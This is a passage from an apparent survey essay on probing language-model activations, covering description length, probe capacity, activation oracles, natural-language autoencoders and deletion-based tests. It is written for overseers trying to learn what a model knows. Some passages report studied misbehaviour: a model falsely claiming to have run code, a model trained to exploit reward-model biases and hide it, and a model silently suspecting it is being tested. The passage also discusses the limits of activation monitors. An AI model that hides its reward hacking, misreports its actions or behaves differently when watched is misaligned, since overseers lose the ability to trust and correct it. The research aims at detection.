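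Their reasoning, like Voita and Titov's about layer 0, relies on knowing beforehand which representation should do best. That is reasonable for BERT, which had already performed well on hard language tasks. An overseer trying to find out whether a model knows something can't check her measure of complexity this way.

### The number of labels changes the ranking

Description length also depends on how many labels Alice sends. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a curve that plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. An ordinary probe score is the height of the curve at one point. Mutual information depends on the height as the number of examples goes to infinity. The length of the online code is approximately the area under the curve from zero to *n*, the number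 of labels sent. If the curves for two representations cross, the representation with the shorter code can therefore change as *n* grows.

Whitney and colleagues compare two representations on a task where the label is whether a secret subset of an input's bits contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is the label itself with random errors, and the other is the raw input. Suppose the input has 100 bits and the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time. With the noisy label, encoding each true label takes about 0.47 bits, however many examples the learner has seen. With the raw input, each label takes a full bit until the learner has seen about 100 suitable examples. The learner can then solve a set of equations to find the subset, and encoding further labels needs no bits. The noisy label gives a shorter code for up to about 210 labels, and the raw input gives a shorter one after that.

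But this assumes that the learner solves equations. MLPs trained in the usual way are known to be bad at learning this kind of rule when it involves many bits, so with a standard probe the noisy answer might stay ahead indefinitely.

The same reversal happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with different amounts of data. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, and the code for layer 1 was 14% longer. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest code, and the code for layer 0 was 76% longer. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one representation looked best with 60 examples, but with 31,936 examples its code was more than twice as long as the best representation's.

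Probing datasets vary enough in size for this to matter. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that common datasets range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000.

Dividing by the size of the dataset doesn't solve the problem. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to test what models that inflect words have learned about speech sounds. To make datasets of different sizes comparable, it divides the length of a code that ignores the activations by the length of the online code. In the example with 1,000 labels, this ratio is 3.6 for representation A and 2.0 for B. With 100,000 labels and the same learning curves, it is 4.98 for A and 4.93 for B, because the difference in length is still 210 bits but the codes are much longer.

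Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples after which the probe's loss is at or below ε. Their surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on *i* examples. With a target of 0.3 bits, A needs 100 examples and has a surplus of about 70 bits, while B needs 400 and has a surplus of about 250. Sending more labels changes none of these numbers. If the target is out of reach with the available data, the method gives a lower bound and doesn't declare a winner. That is what happened for all three ELMo layers with 461 examples.

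Someone still has to choose the target. If it were 0.1 bits, neither A nor B would ever reach it. Someone also has to choose the probe and training procedure, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge.

Most researchers who use description length today treat it as a more robust replacement for accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for example, uses it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. Description length is less sensitive to those settings, at least among similar probes, but it also depends on the size of the dataset, which is easy to overlook.

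### What the prior leaves out

Pimentel and colleagues object to description length mainly because the result depends on the prior, which a researcher can always "hack" to make the probes she likes look simple. For example, if Alice and Bob's prior gives a probability of one half to the probe that decrypts the RSA messages, Alice can send that probe in one bit and then any number of labels with almost no additional bits.

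The online code has no explicit prior, but the starting weights and the training procedure serve as one. If the shared probe starts out as a large language model that can already produce the answers, the message will be short regardless of what the activations contain.

A more neutral prior doesn't entirely solve the problem, because description length measures how long a rule is and ignores how hard it is to find. A program that decrypts RSA is short, and a typical key adds only a few thousand bits, so the shortest message for a million labelled ciphertexts would include the key and be far shorter than a million bits. In practice, both codes would need about one bit per label, because no known training procedure could find the key from the labels. An overseer would want this result, but it comes from the limits of training rather than from description length itself.

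*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of some data when computation is limited. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is almost the same as the probe's share of the online code.

Description length improves on accuracy in the case of Noor and the milk. The MLP probe that computes her belief from the two separate facts has nine weights. If a layer already encodes her belief, a linear probe with one input and two weights is enough. At about 7 bits per weight, the MLP probe takes 63 bits and the linear probe takes 14, so the code is shorter for the layer that already encodes her belief, as it should be. But the difference is only 49 bits, or 0.05 bits per label for 1,000 stories, which could easily be too small to notice beside the other parts of the code.

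### Eliciting and teaching

Researchers have recently applied the online code to fine-tuning, in which the language model's own weights change and there is no separate probe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already had or teaches it a new one. The model may fail the task beforehand in both cases, so its initial score doesn't help. They define

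EDL = L_online − n × L_test

where L_online is the cost of sending the training labels with the model as it learns, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. In the example with 1,000 labels, EDL is 80 bits for A and 290 for B, the same as the cost of the probe.

When a model already has the ability, a few examples may be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily in this case as the training set grows. When the ability is new and has several parts, the EDL per example may rise at first, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the parts. They report these patterns in experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. First teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information thresholds for a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*,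 the paper on the experiments, reports that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

This is probably the best evidence that we can infer something about what a model has already learned from a short code, since the researchers changed what the model had learned and the measurement changed as expected. But Donoway and colleagues say that EDL doesn't measure knowledge in any philosophical sense. A model can learn to predict labels from superficial regularities. EDL can be low either because the model already did the task well before fine-tuning or because the labels are random and it learned nothing. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so the same model and data can give different values.

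The closest this work comes to a numerical boundary is a result about small adapters, which are extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight when the model already has the ability, and at more than 1 bit when it doesn't. These values are rough and empirical, with a gap between 0.1 and 1, and Donoway and colleagues leave open why they arise. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that the share of the performance gap closed by fine-tuning follows a logistic curve as the number of trained weights increases. The curve rises smoothly, so any cutoff on it would be a convention.

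Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, faced a similar choice of capacity when looking for behaviours that models show only in unusual situations. They fine-tuned a random fraction of a model's trainable weights on examples of a behaviour, then divided the score by the one from training all the weights. One model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier search had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The choice of fraction mattered because the model learned none of the behaviours with too few weights and all three with the full set.

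The best fraction of weights varied. For most of the behaviours that Kane and colleagues planted in a smaller model, 3% to 10% of the weights best separated the altered model from a control, but for laziness it was 10% to 50%. Gemma 3's tendency to sound distressed needed 15% to 25% in one experiment and 5% in another. The researchers therefore compare each result with control models or behaviours instead of relying on a fixed threshold. They study behaviour rather than knowledge, but they face the same problem of choosing a capacity.

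An overseer can at least set a threshold that suits her purposes. If she can collect only 200 labels, she can use the information in representation A but not in B. If she can collect 1,000, she can use both, although neither network has changed.

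## When the probe, and not the model, supplies the answer

An overseer who picks a probe to suit the labels she can afford finds out whether she can get an answer. She doesn't find out where it came from. If the probe worked the answer out for itself, its score is no guide to what the model knows, and the probe will let her down on questions that only the model could have answered. Here is the worry as an argument:

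1. A probe's success is evidence that the model knows the answer only if the probe couldn't have worked it out unaided.
2. A probe too weak to work out the answer may also be too weak to read it from a model that has it.
3. The capacity it takes to work out an answer, or to read it, differs from question to question.
4. So no single limit on capacity suits every question.

*Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) describes a similar problem, a three-way trade-off in which simple tasks reveal little about a modern representation, complex tasks often need a complex classifier, and a complex classifier may solve the task whatever the representation contains.

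### Reading an answer and working it out

A network's activations identify its input, so a probe with enough capacity and training could work out by itself anything that the input determines. The relevant question is whether the particular probe, trained on the labels it was given, could have succeeded with a network that hadn't worked out the answer.

Even so, "only if" is too strong. Suppose a probe succeeds on 95% of the models that have worked out the answer and on 40% of those that haven't. An overseer who initially gave a model a 50% chance of having worked out the answer should raise that to about 70% after the probe succeeds. The success is weak evidence about the model, even though the probe can sometimes find the answer on its own.

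Whether a probe is too weak depends on how the model stores the answer. Let *r* be the smallest capacity at which a probe can read the answer from a model that stores it, and *s* the smallest at which a probe can compute the answer from a model that doesn't. A probe with a capacity of at least *r* but less than *s* distinguishes the two models, because it succeeds only on the one that stores the answer. If *s* is no larger than *r*, no such capacity exists.

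An MLP probe with two hidden units can compute Noor's belief about the milk from two separate facts, but a linear probe can't. If the model stores the belief along a direction, a linear probe is a clean test because it can read the belief but can't compute it. If the model stores the belief in concentric shells, a probe needs at least as many hidden units to read it as to compute it, so no limit on hidden units would let a probe read the belief but not compute it.

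The conclusion therefore holds, but it rules out only a single limit for all questions. A given question may still have a wide gap between *r* and *s*. An overseer can estimate *s* by training probes on networks she knows lack the answer. She can't estimate *r* this way because it depends on how this particular model stores the answer, so a probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success.

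Levy and colleagues give an example of a probe too weak to detect information that is present. They applied an algorithm designed to remove gender bias from BERT's word vectors, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, no better than guessing. The probe was bound to fail, because the algorithm removes exactly the information a linear classifier can use. Two measures that need no training changed little. A measure that compares words' similarity to career and family vocabulary fell from 1.17 to 1.13, and the correlation between a word's bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

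Levy and colleagues recommend reporting such measures alongside probes because the measures use no trained classifier that could account for the result. They apply to sets of words, so they can show that bias remains in a vocabulary, but an overseer can't use them to determine whether a single new statement is true.

### Hard problems and simple readouts

The best reply to the argument is that the model and the probe must together do all the computation needed to answer a question. If the question takes a lot of computation and the probe can do very little, then a successful probe shows that the model did the rest.

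Suppose a network reads a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes, and a linear probe on one layer predicts whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. There is no known fast way to determine this without factoring the number. A linear probe performs only a few thousand operations, so if the probe is right about new numbers nearly every time, the network must have done practically all the work of factoring them. More generally, if answering a question takes at least *W* operations and the probe performs *w*, the network has performed at least *W* − *w*.

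*W* has to be the work that remains after learning from the training labels, because training a probe is also computation. Labels can reveal things that are hard to discover, as a key makes an RSA message easy to decrypt. Also, when people call a problem hard, they usually mean that nobody has found a shortcut, and they rarely have a proof that the problem is hard.

A dataset can also let a probe score well on a hard problem without solving it. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions with right and wrong answers. They noticed that the right answers were mostly short names while the wrong ones were full sentences, so a probe could have scored well by detecting length. Before training any probes, they had GPT-4o rewrite the wrong answers in the short style.

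Their main experiments are a good test of the reply. They probed Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after it had read a problem and before it had written a word of its answer. In the zebra puzzles, the model has to work out from a list of clues who lives in which house. In the syllogisms, it has to chain between 3 and 25 steps, such as "All W are Rho" and "All Rho are S", to find how two terms are related. These are some of the probes' accuracies, in per cent:

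| Task | Guessing | Untrained network | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, easy, true or false | 50.0 | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| Zebra puzzles, hard, name the resident | 22.2 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| Syllogisms, hard, true or false | 50.0 | 51.7 | 92.4 |
| Syllogisms, hard, name the relation | 25.0 | 35.3 | 89.1 |
| Syllogisms, medium, name the relation | 25.0 | 55.0 | 100.0 |
| Syllogisms, easy, name the relation | 25.0 | 57.2 | 100.0 |

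Zhang and colleagues' claim that the untrained network stays close to guessing is true of most of their tasks but plainly false of the last two rows, probably because of a shortcut. In the easy and medium syllogisms, every premise is necessary for the conclusion. By the rules of the syllogism, a negative premise then makes the conclusion negative, and a premise that begins "There exists one" generally limits the conclusion to "There exists one" as well. So one can often name the relation by checking which kinds of premise occur, without following the chain. Random layers probably preserve enough about the words for a linear classifier to do some of this.

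The other rows fit this explanation. The hard version adds irrelevant premises, which spoil the shortcut, and the untrained network's score drops to 35%. In the true-or-false version, the probe would also have to compare the proposed relation with the premises. This comparison is the exclusive-or problem again, and the untrained network scores close to 50%.

The pre-trained model's perfect scores on the easier syllogisms could come from the same shortcut. Its 89% and 92% on the hard ones are better evidence that it follows the chain, because doing so would be hard for a probe with so little computing power. But even there, the network may have done nine steps out of ten and the probe the last. This difference hardly matters to an overseer who wants to know whether a model is doing dangerous reasoning, but it does matter if she wants to say that the model has reached a particular conclusion.

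The reply fails for tasks that take almost no work. Labeling each English word with its most common part of speech is 86% accurate, so a probe that reaches 97% may not have gotten much information from the model.

### A bound on what the probe can add

Zhang and colleagues also tried to prove that their probe couldn't have supplied the answers. They imagine a probe whose trained weights hold at most *P* bits of information, and *N* examples, each given one of two labels by a fair coin flip unrelated to the activations.

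The labels contain *N* bits of uncertainty. They can affect the probe's predictions only through its weights, so the predictions can remove at most *P* of those bits. That leaves an average of at least 1 − P/N bits per label. If a fraction *a* of the predictions is right, the uncertainty that remains per label is at most h(a), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. So h(a) must be at least 1 − P/N, which forces *a* towards one half when *P* is small. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the expected accuracy:

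accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

A probe that holds one bit for every 100 examples can reach at most about 56% accuracy on its own. With four times as many examples, the limit falls to about 53%, because the advantage over guessing shrinks with the square root of the number of bits per example. Zhang and colleagues infer that if a probe is highly accurate on enough examples, the model's existing weights must contain significant information about the labels.

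This doesn't follow for real tasks, because their labels follow rules. The MLP probe that combines the two facts about Noor takes about 63 bits to describe. For 20,000 stories with coin-flip labels, the bound would limit its accuracy to about 53%. With the real labels it gets 100%, on a layer that hasn't combined the facts. A high score shows that the labels aren't random, but this can be because the model worked out the answer or because a short rule links the answer to something simple in the activations. To bound how much of a real task the probe does, one would need the length of the shortest such rule, and there is no general way to compute it.

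The bound also concerns accuracy on the training examples. When labels are assigned by coin flip, no probe, whatever its capacity, can beat guessing on new examples, so the bound gives no further information about the held-out scores that researchers normally report.

The limit is also too loose for the experiments it accompanies. The zebra puzzles had 20,000 training examples, so the limit falls below 100% only if *P* is under about 14,400 bits. Qwen2.5-7B's activation vectors have 3,584 numbers. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier of that size can produce about 2^13,600 different labellings of 20,000 examples, which already puts the limit at 98.5%. The probe also had other trained parts: vectors for a few marker tokens that Zhang and colleagues added after each problem, and an adjustment to the model's table of token vectors. Nearly all the evidence that the model, and not the probe,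 supplies the answer therefore comes from the comparison with an untrained network.

The reasoning behind the bound is more useful for arbitrary facts, such as which rivers flow through Spain, because there is no short rule for working them out. If a linear probe is trained on 4,000 statements about metals and then correctly classifies statements about rivers, it can't have got the facts about rivers from its training labels, however much computation it could do. The model must have supplied those facts, as long as the false statements don't simply sound odder than the true ones.

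### Taking away one source at a time

Theory seldom settles whether the probe or the model supplied the answer, so researchers use baselines that remove one possible source of it. A probe on an untrained network still has the input and its own training labels, but nothing that the network learned. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on untrained recurrent networks predicted grammatical labels surprisingly well, but not when the probes were trained on fewer examples. The comparison therefore holds only for the number of training examples used.

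Comparing a pre-trained model's score with an untrained network's can also overstate what the model knows. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments, the trained marker vectors enter at the bottom of the network and pass through every layer, so they can prompt a pre-trained model to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. An untrained network has no skills to prompt. The difference between the two scores therefore includes what a well-chosen prompt can get out of the model, as well as what the model had already worked out. An overseer may accept this, since she wants the information however she gets it.

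An input-only baseline gives a comparable classifier the text instead of the network's activations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows why the baseline may need more than the text. The study looked for signs that a language model represents the options it doesn't take. The model chose an action in a small symbolic world, and a probe had to identify where an unchosen action would lead, using the model's activations from before its answer. The probe scored 0.020 on matched pairs of worlds, while a baseline given the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

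A follow-up showed that a decoder could sometimes use the model's choice to identify the right answer among the other candidates by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the model's choice, the candidates and their activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical, but a change in the rules switched the right answer. A decoder given only this information must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18). Sion doesn't take this as evidence for or against the model representing the alternatives.

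A third baseline recovers the prompt from the activations and answers the question from the recovered text. It is fairer than giving a classifier the original text, because a layer may have lost part of the input. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the activations contain more than the prompt. This is a serious problem for the strongest probes now in use, which are themselves language models.

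### Probes that answer in words

A language-model decoder takes activations from one model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary language. The decoder is often a copy of the target, with billions of weights and everything it learned in pre-training. It exceeds every capacity limit discussed so far.

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training if the decoder and the target are the same model. It copies an activation into the model while the model processes a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and the model then continues that prompt. In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues instead trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. The answers come from instructions in the original conversation. For example, if someone has told an assistant to bring up quantum mechanics, the answer to a question about what it will discuss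 is "quantum mechanics".

Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles, and they first train the decoder to reconstruct the text that the target was reading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this stage improves the answers. In one version, the decoder reproduces up to 50 tokens that came before the activation. A decoder could answer a question by recovering the prompt from the activation and then working out the answer from the prompt, and this stage also trains it to do the first step.

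Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoders do more than this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as what one can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They began with a benchmark from earlier work, which asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder trained on LatentQA averaged 64% and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given the text and the question but no activations. On Ministral-8B, this text-only baseline averaged 68%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder and 27% for Patchscopes.

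They next trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to recover the prompt from layer 15 activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. Llama again averaged 64% over the six kinds of fact.

These results show that the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they don't show which one is right. The target and the decoder were versions of the same model and had learned roughly the same facts, so a decoder that faithfully read the answer from the target would have scored about as well as one that recovered the question and answered it itself.

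### Giving the two models different knowledge

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues therefore invented people with favourite foods, sports and other preferences, and trained only the target on their biographies. In one version, names and preferences followed national stereotypes. In another, they shuffled the preferences among the people so that a decoder could no longer guess them from a name. On the shuffled version, the decoder trained on LatentQA scored between 0% and 8%, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts that the target had learned. In a version with made-up names and made-up preferences, both decoders scored zero on everything.

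A score of zero counts against the decoders only if the facts were in the activations. A model can learn a fact without retrieving it each time it reads a name. In a larger version of the experiment, with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe trained on the target's activations scored between 18% and 38%. Guessing would get at least 10%, so the activations may not have held much for a decoder to find.

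Two later experiments give stronger evidence. When the researchers trained both the target and the decoder on the invented people, the LatentQA decoder averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. When they trained only the decoder, so that the target had no knowledge of these people, the averages were 27% and 37%. Decoders that report the target's knowledge should have done worse in the second experiment. These did no worse, so their answers must have come from guessing or from their own knowledge.

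Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. The researchers suspect that their narrow training data made these problems worse. They also note that a decoder can use the question itself to guess an answer, so an unprompted description is better evidence.

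### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, don't use questions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes English as replacing the compressed code of an ordinary autoencoder.

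Both models start as copies of the target. They first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked what a model reading the text must be "thinking about". Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Accuracy, measured as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction explains, was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

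The reward doesn't require descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and that the rate stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable on themes than on details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records cited a source that the passage never mentions. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check single claims.

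Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes this to the training objective, which rewards a description for leading back to its own activation but not for ruling out a false account of that activation. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor and compared true descriptions with rivals. The true descriptions won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Against rivals that differed in a single false claim, they won only 60.2% of the time (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points), which is barely distinguishable from chance.

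The test covers one autoencoder and treats the verbaliser's own description as the true account. Such descriptions contain errors, which could have pushed the result towards 50%. Still, the stand-in had an advantage over any human because it could compare each account with the actual activation.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the reward used to train the verbaliser. Under the old reward, two descriptions that implied quite different ranges of possible activations earned the same score if the best single guess was the same for both. The new reward depends on how probable the description makes the true activation within the range it implies. In three families of open models, this change slowed the growth in false claims and kept the descriptions as useful as before.

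### Do the descriptions go beyond the text?

The best evidence that verbalisers get their answers from the model's activations comes from cases where the text doesn't state the answer and the verbaliser hasn't learned it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, so the secret wasn't in their weights, yet they named it at 14% to 27% of positions. However, a verbaliser that recovered the text from the activations might have guessed the word from the hints. The right baseline would be how often a reader who sees only the text guesses the word.

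Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included fabricated documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, and some descriptions named the study, which the autoencoder's own training text didn't mention.

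But both halves of the autoencoder began as copies of the audited model, so their weights already held some knowledge of the documents. The descriptions may reflect that knowledge as well as the activations. This hardly matters to an auditor, who has still uncovered what the model knows because the copies inherited that knowledge from it, but it matters to anyone claiming that the model was thinking about the study when it produced a given answer.

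The researchers also used descriptions to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. At least one sampled description suggested this in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, and in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion. But a decoder that recovered the prompt might infer from it that the model was being tested, so the comparison can't rule out that the suspicion came from the decoder. In a further experiment, the researchers added a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while keeping the prompts the same. The descriptions changed in the expected direction, so they respond to something in the activations besides the prompt.

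Denamganaï gives a general reason why stronger tests are hard to find. When the transcript settles a claim, a monitor that reads activations can't beat one that reads the transcript. And most claims that researchers can easily check are ones the transcript settles.

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and its interest in reading activations has grown since. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team had turned from fully explaining networks towards nearer-term safety work. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.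 Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a transcript may not settle.

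## Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

Under the candidate definition, a model accessibly knows a fact that a probe can decode, even if the fact doesn't affect what the model does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a general problem for probing that probes can decode information the model doesn't use.

### A letter that makes no difference

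In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a task in which one property was irrelevant. They trained a small recurrent network to read two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and decide whether both began with the same letter. In a random half of the strings, they inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter. The *c* did not affect the right answer, so a network could ignore it without losing accuracy.

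They then froze the network and trained MLP probes to tell whether a string contained a *c*. The probes scored well above chance, whether they had 10 hidden units per layer or 1,000. Shrinking the network's vectors from 600 numbers to 10 lowered the probes' accuracy but left the network's accuracy on its task about the same, so a network with smaller vectors seems to keep less irrelevant information.

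This is less surprising if different inputs nearly always have different activations. Training did not reward the network for keeping track of the *c* or for discarding it.

Ravichander and colleagues found the same with real sentences. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on one of these networks and 82.9% on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would score 50%. Most of the accuracy above guessing came from the pre-trained word vectors that both networks started with. With random initial vectors, the scores were 63.1% and 63.8%. A researcher who probed only the ordinary network might have concluded that it used tense for its task.

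### Deleting what the probe found

To find out whether a model uses some information, one can remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on the model's activations.
2. Delete the directions the probe uses. For a single direction *u* of length 1, this replaces each activation vector *h* with h − (h · u)u.
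3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its directions too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does more than one percentage point better than always giving the commonest label.
5. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

Deleting directions can harm a model's performance regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, in per cent except for the number of directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94% of the time before any deletion.

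| Property | Commonest label | Linear probe | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
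| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a model may not use information that can be decoded from it. A probe can identify phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with how much a property matters to the model. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy is about −0.09. But with six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't have been statistically significant. The result also depends on how we measure importance. If we subtract the drop caused by random deletion, the correlation calculated from the same table is 0.58. I would put more weight on the evidence from phrase boundaries than on the correlation.

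The top row is also doubtful. BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, with little information of any kind. To check whether a deletion had removed more than the intended property, the researchers gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, this raised word accuracy to 97%. With dependency labels it reached only 74%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

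When the experiment was repeated with the word hidden, as it is in most of BERT's training, deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy far more for some kinds of words than for others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

Other studies suggest that probes often find information the model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues took a probe that predicts whether a verb's subject is singular or plural and used it to adjust a language model's activations. This had little effect on the model's predictions in general, but improved them on sentences designed to test agreement between subject and verb. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length,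 the more consistent a model's predictions were with it.

### The second copy

Repeated deletion is laborious, and many researchers delete only the direction that one probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows why this isn't enough. Suppose a network stores a binary fact *y* twice, so that its activations are (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the fact perfectly. If the rest of the network uses the first number, it fails at its task even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network didn't need the fact.

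The study tested this on small networks of five designs, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a running count is odd or even, combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After the researcher deleted one direction, a newly trained probe came within two percentage points of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the nesting task, one design lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

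Deleting many directions showed that the networks were using the information in the other two tasks, odd-or-even counts and permutations. Deleting one direction had suggested otherwise, because it caused a drop of at most 5%. The study measures damage as a relative drop, (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance), where "ablated" is the network's accuracy after the deletion. A drop of 1 means that the network does no better than guessing. Repeated deletion gave relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while deleting as many random directions gave at most 0.04.

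This may also apply to the stories about Noor and the milk. Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction for a character's belief didn't improve the model's answers, but the model could have been using information about the belief from somewhere else.

Repeated deletion has the same weakness in a milder form, as *Refit the Probe*'s own results show. In an LSTM, deleting 100 of 128 directions removed nearly all the network's ability to track odd and even counts, but a new probe could still tell them apart with 86% accuracy. By the argument about the second copy, this shows only that the network needed those particular directions, not that it needed the information. In one run of another design, deletion reduced linear probes to guessing but the network carried on as before, presumably because the information survived in a nonlinear form. Nobody yet has a method that hides information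 from every nonlinear probe. *Refit the Probe* cites an attempt that worked against one kind but not others.

When researchers test whether a model uses a fact by deleting information about it, the result depends on which probes they want to prevent from decoding that information. They therefore still have to choose a probe capacity, which determines how thoroughly they delete the information.

### Swapping instead of deleting

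The same thing happens if researchers change information instead of deleting it. Sutter and colleagues, who proved that an unlimited translation can match any network to any algorithm, tested this on sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task first works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then names the other person.

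To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers take its activations on two sentences and apply a reversible transformation to both. They swap the part that is supposed to hold the giver's position in one transformed vector for the same part of the other, reverse the transformation, and let the network finish. The swap succeeds if the network names the person that the algorithm would name after the same swap. The researchers train the transformation to make as many swaps succeed as possible.

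A powerful translation can do this with almost any network because the activations identify the sentence, so the translation itself can compute the giver's position. If, for each name, some activations lead the network to produce it, the translation can select those when converting back to activations.

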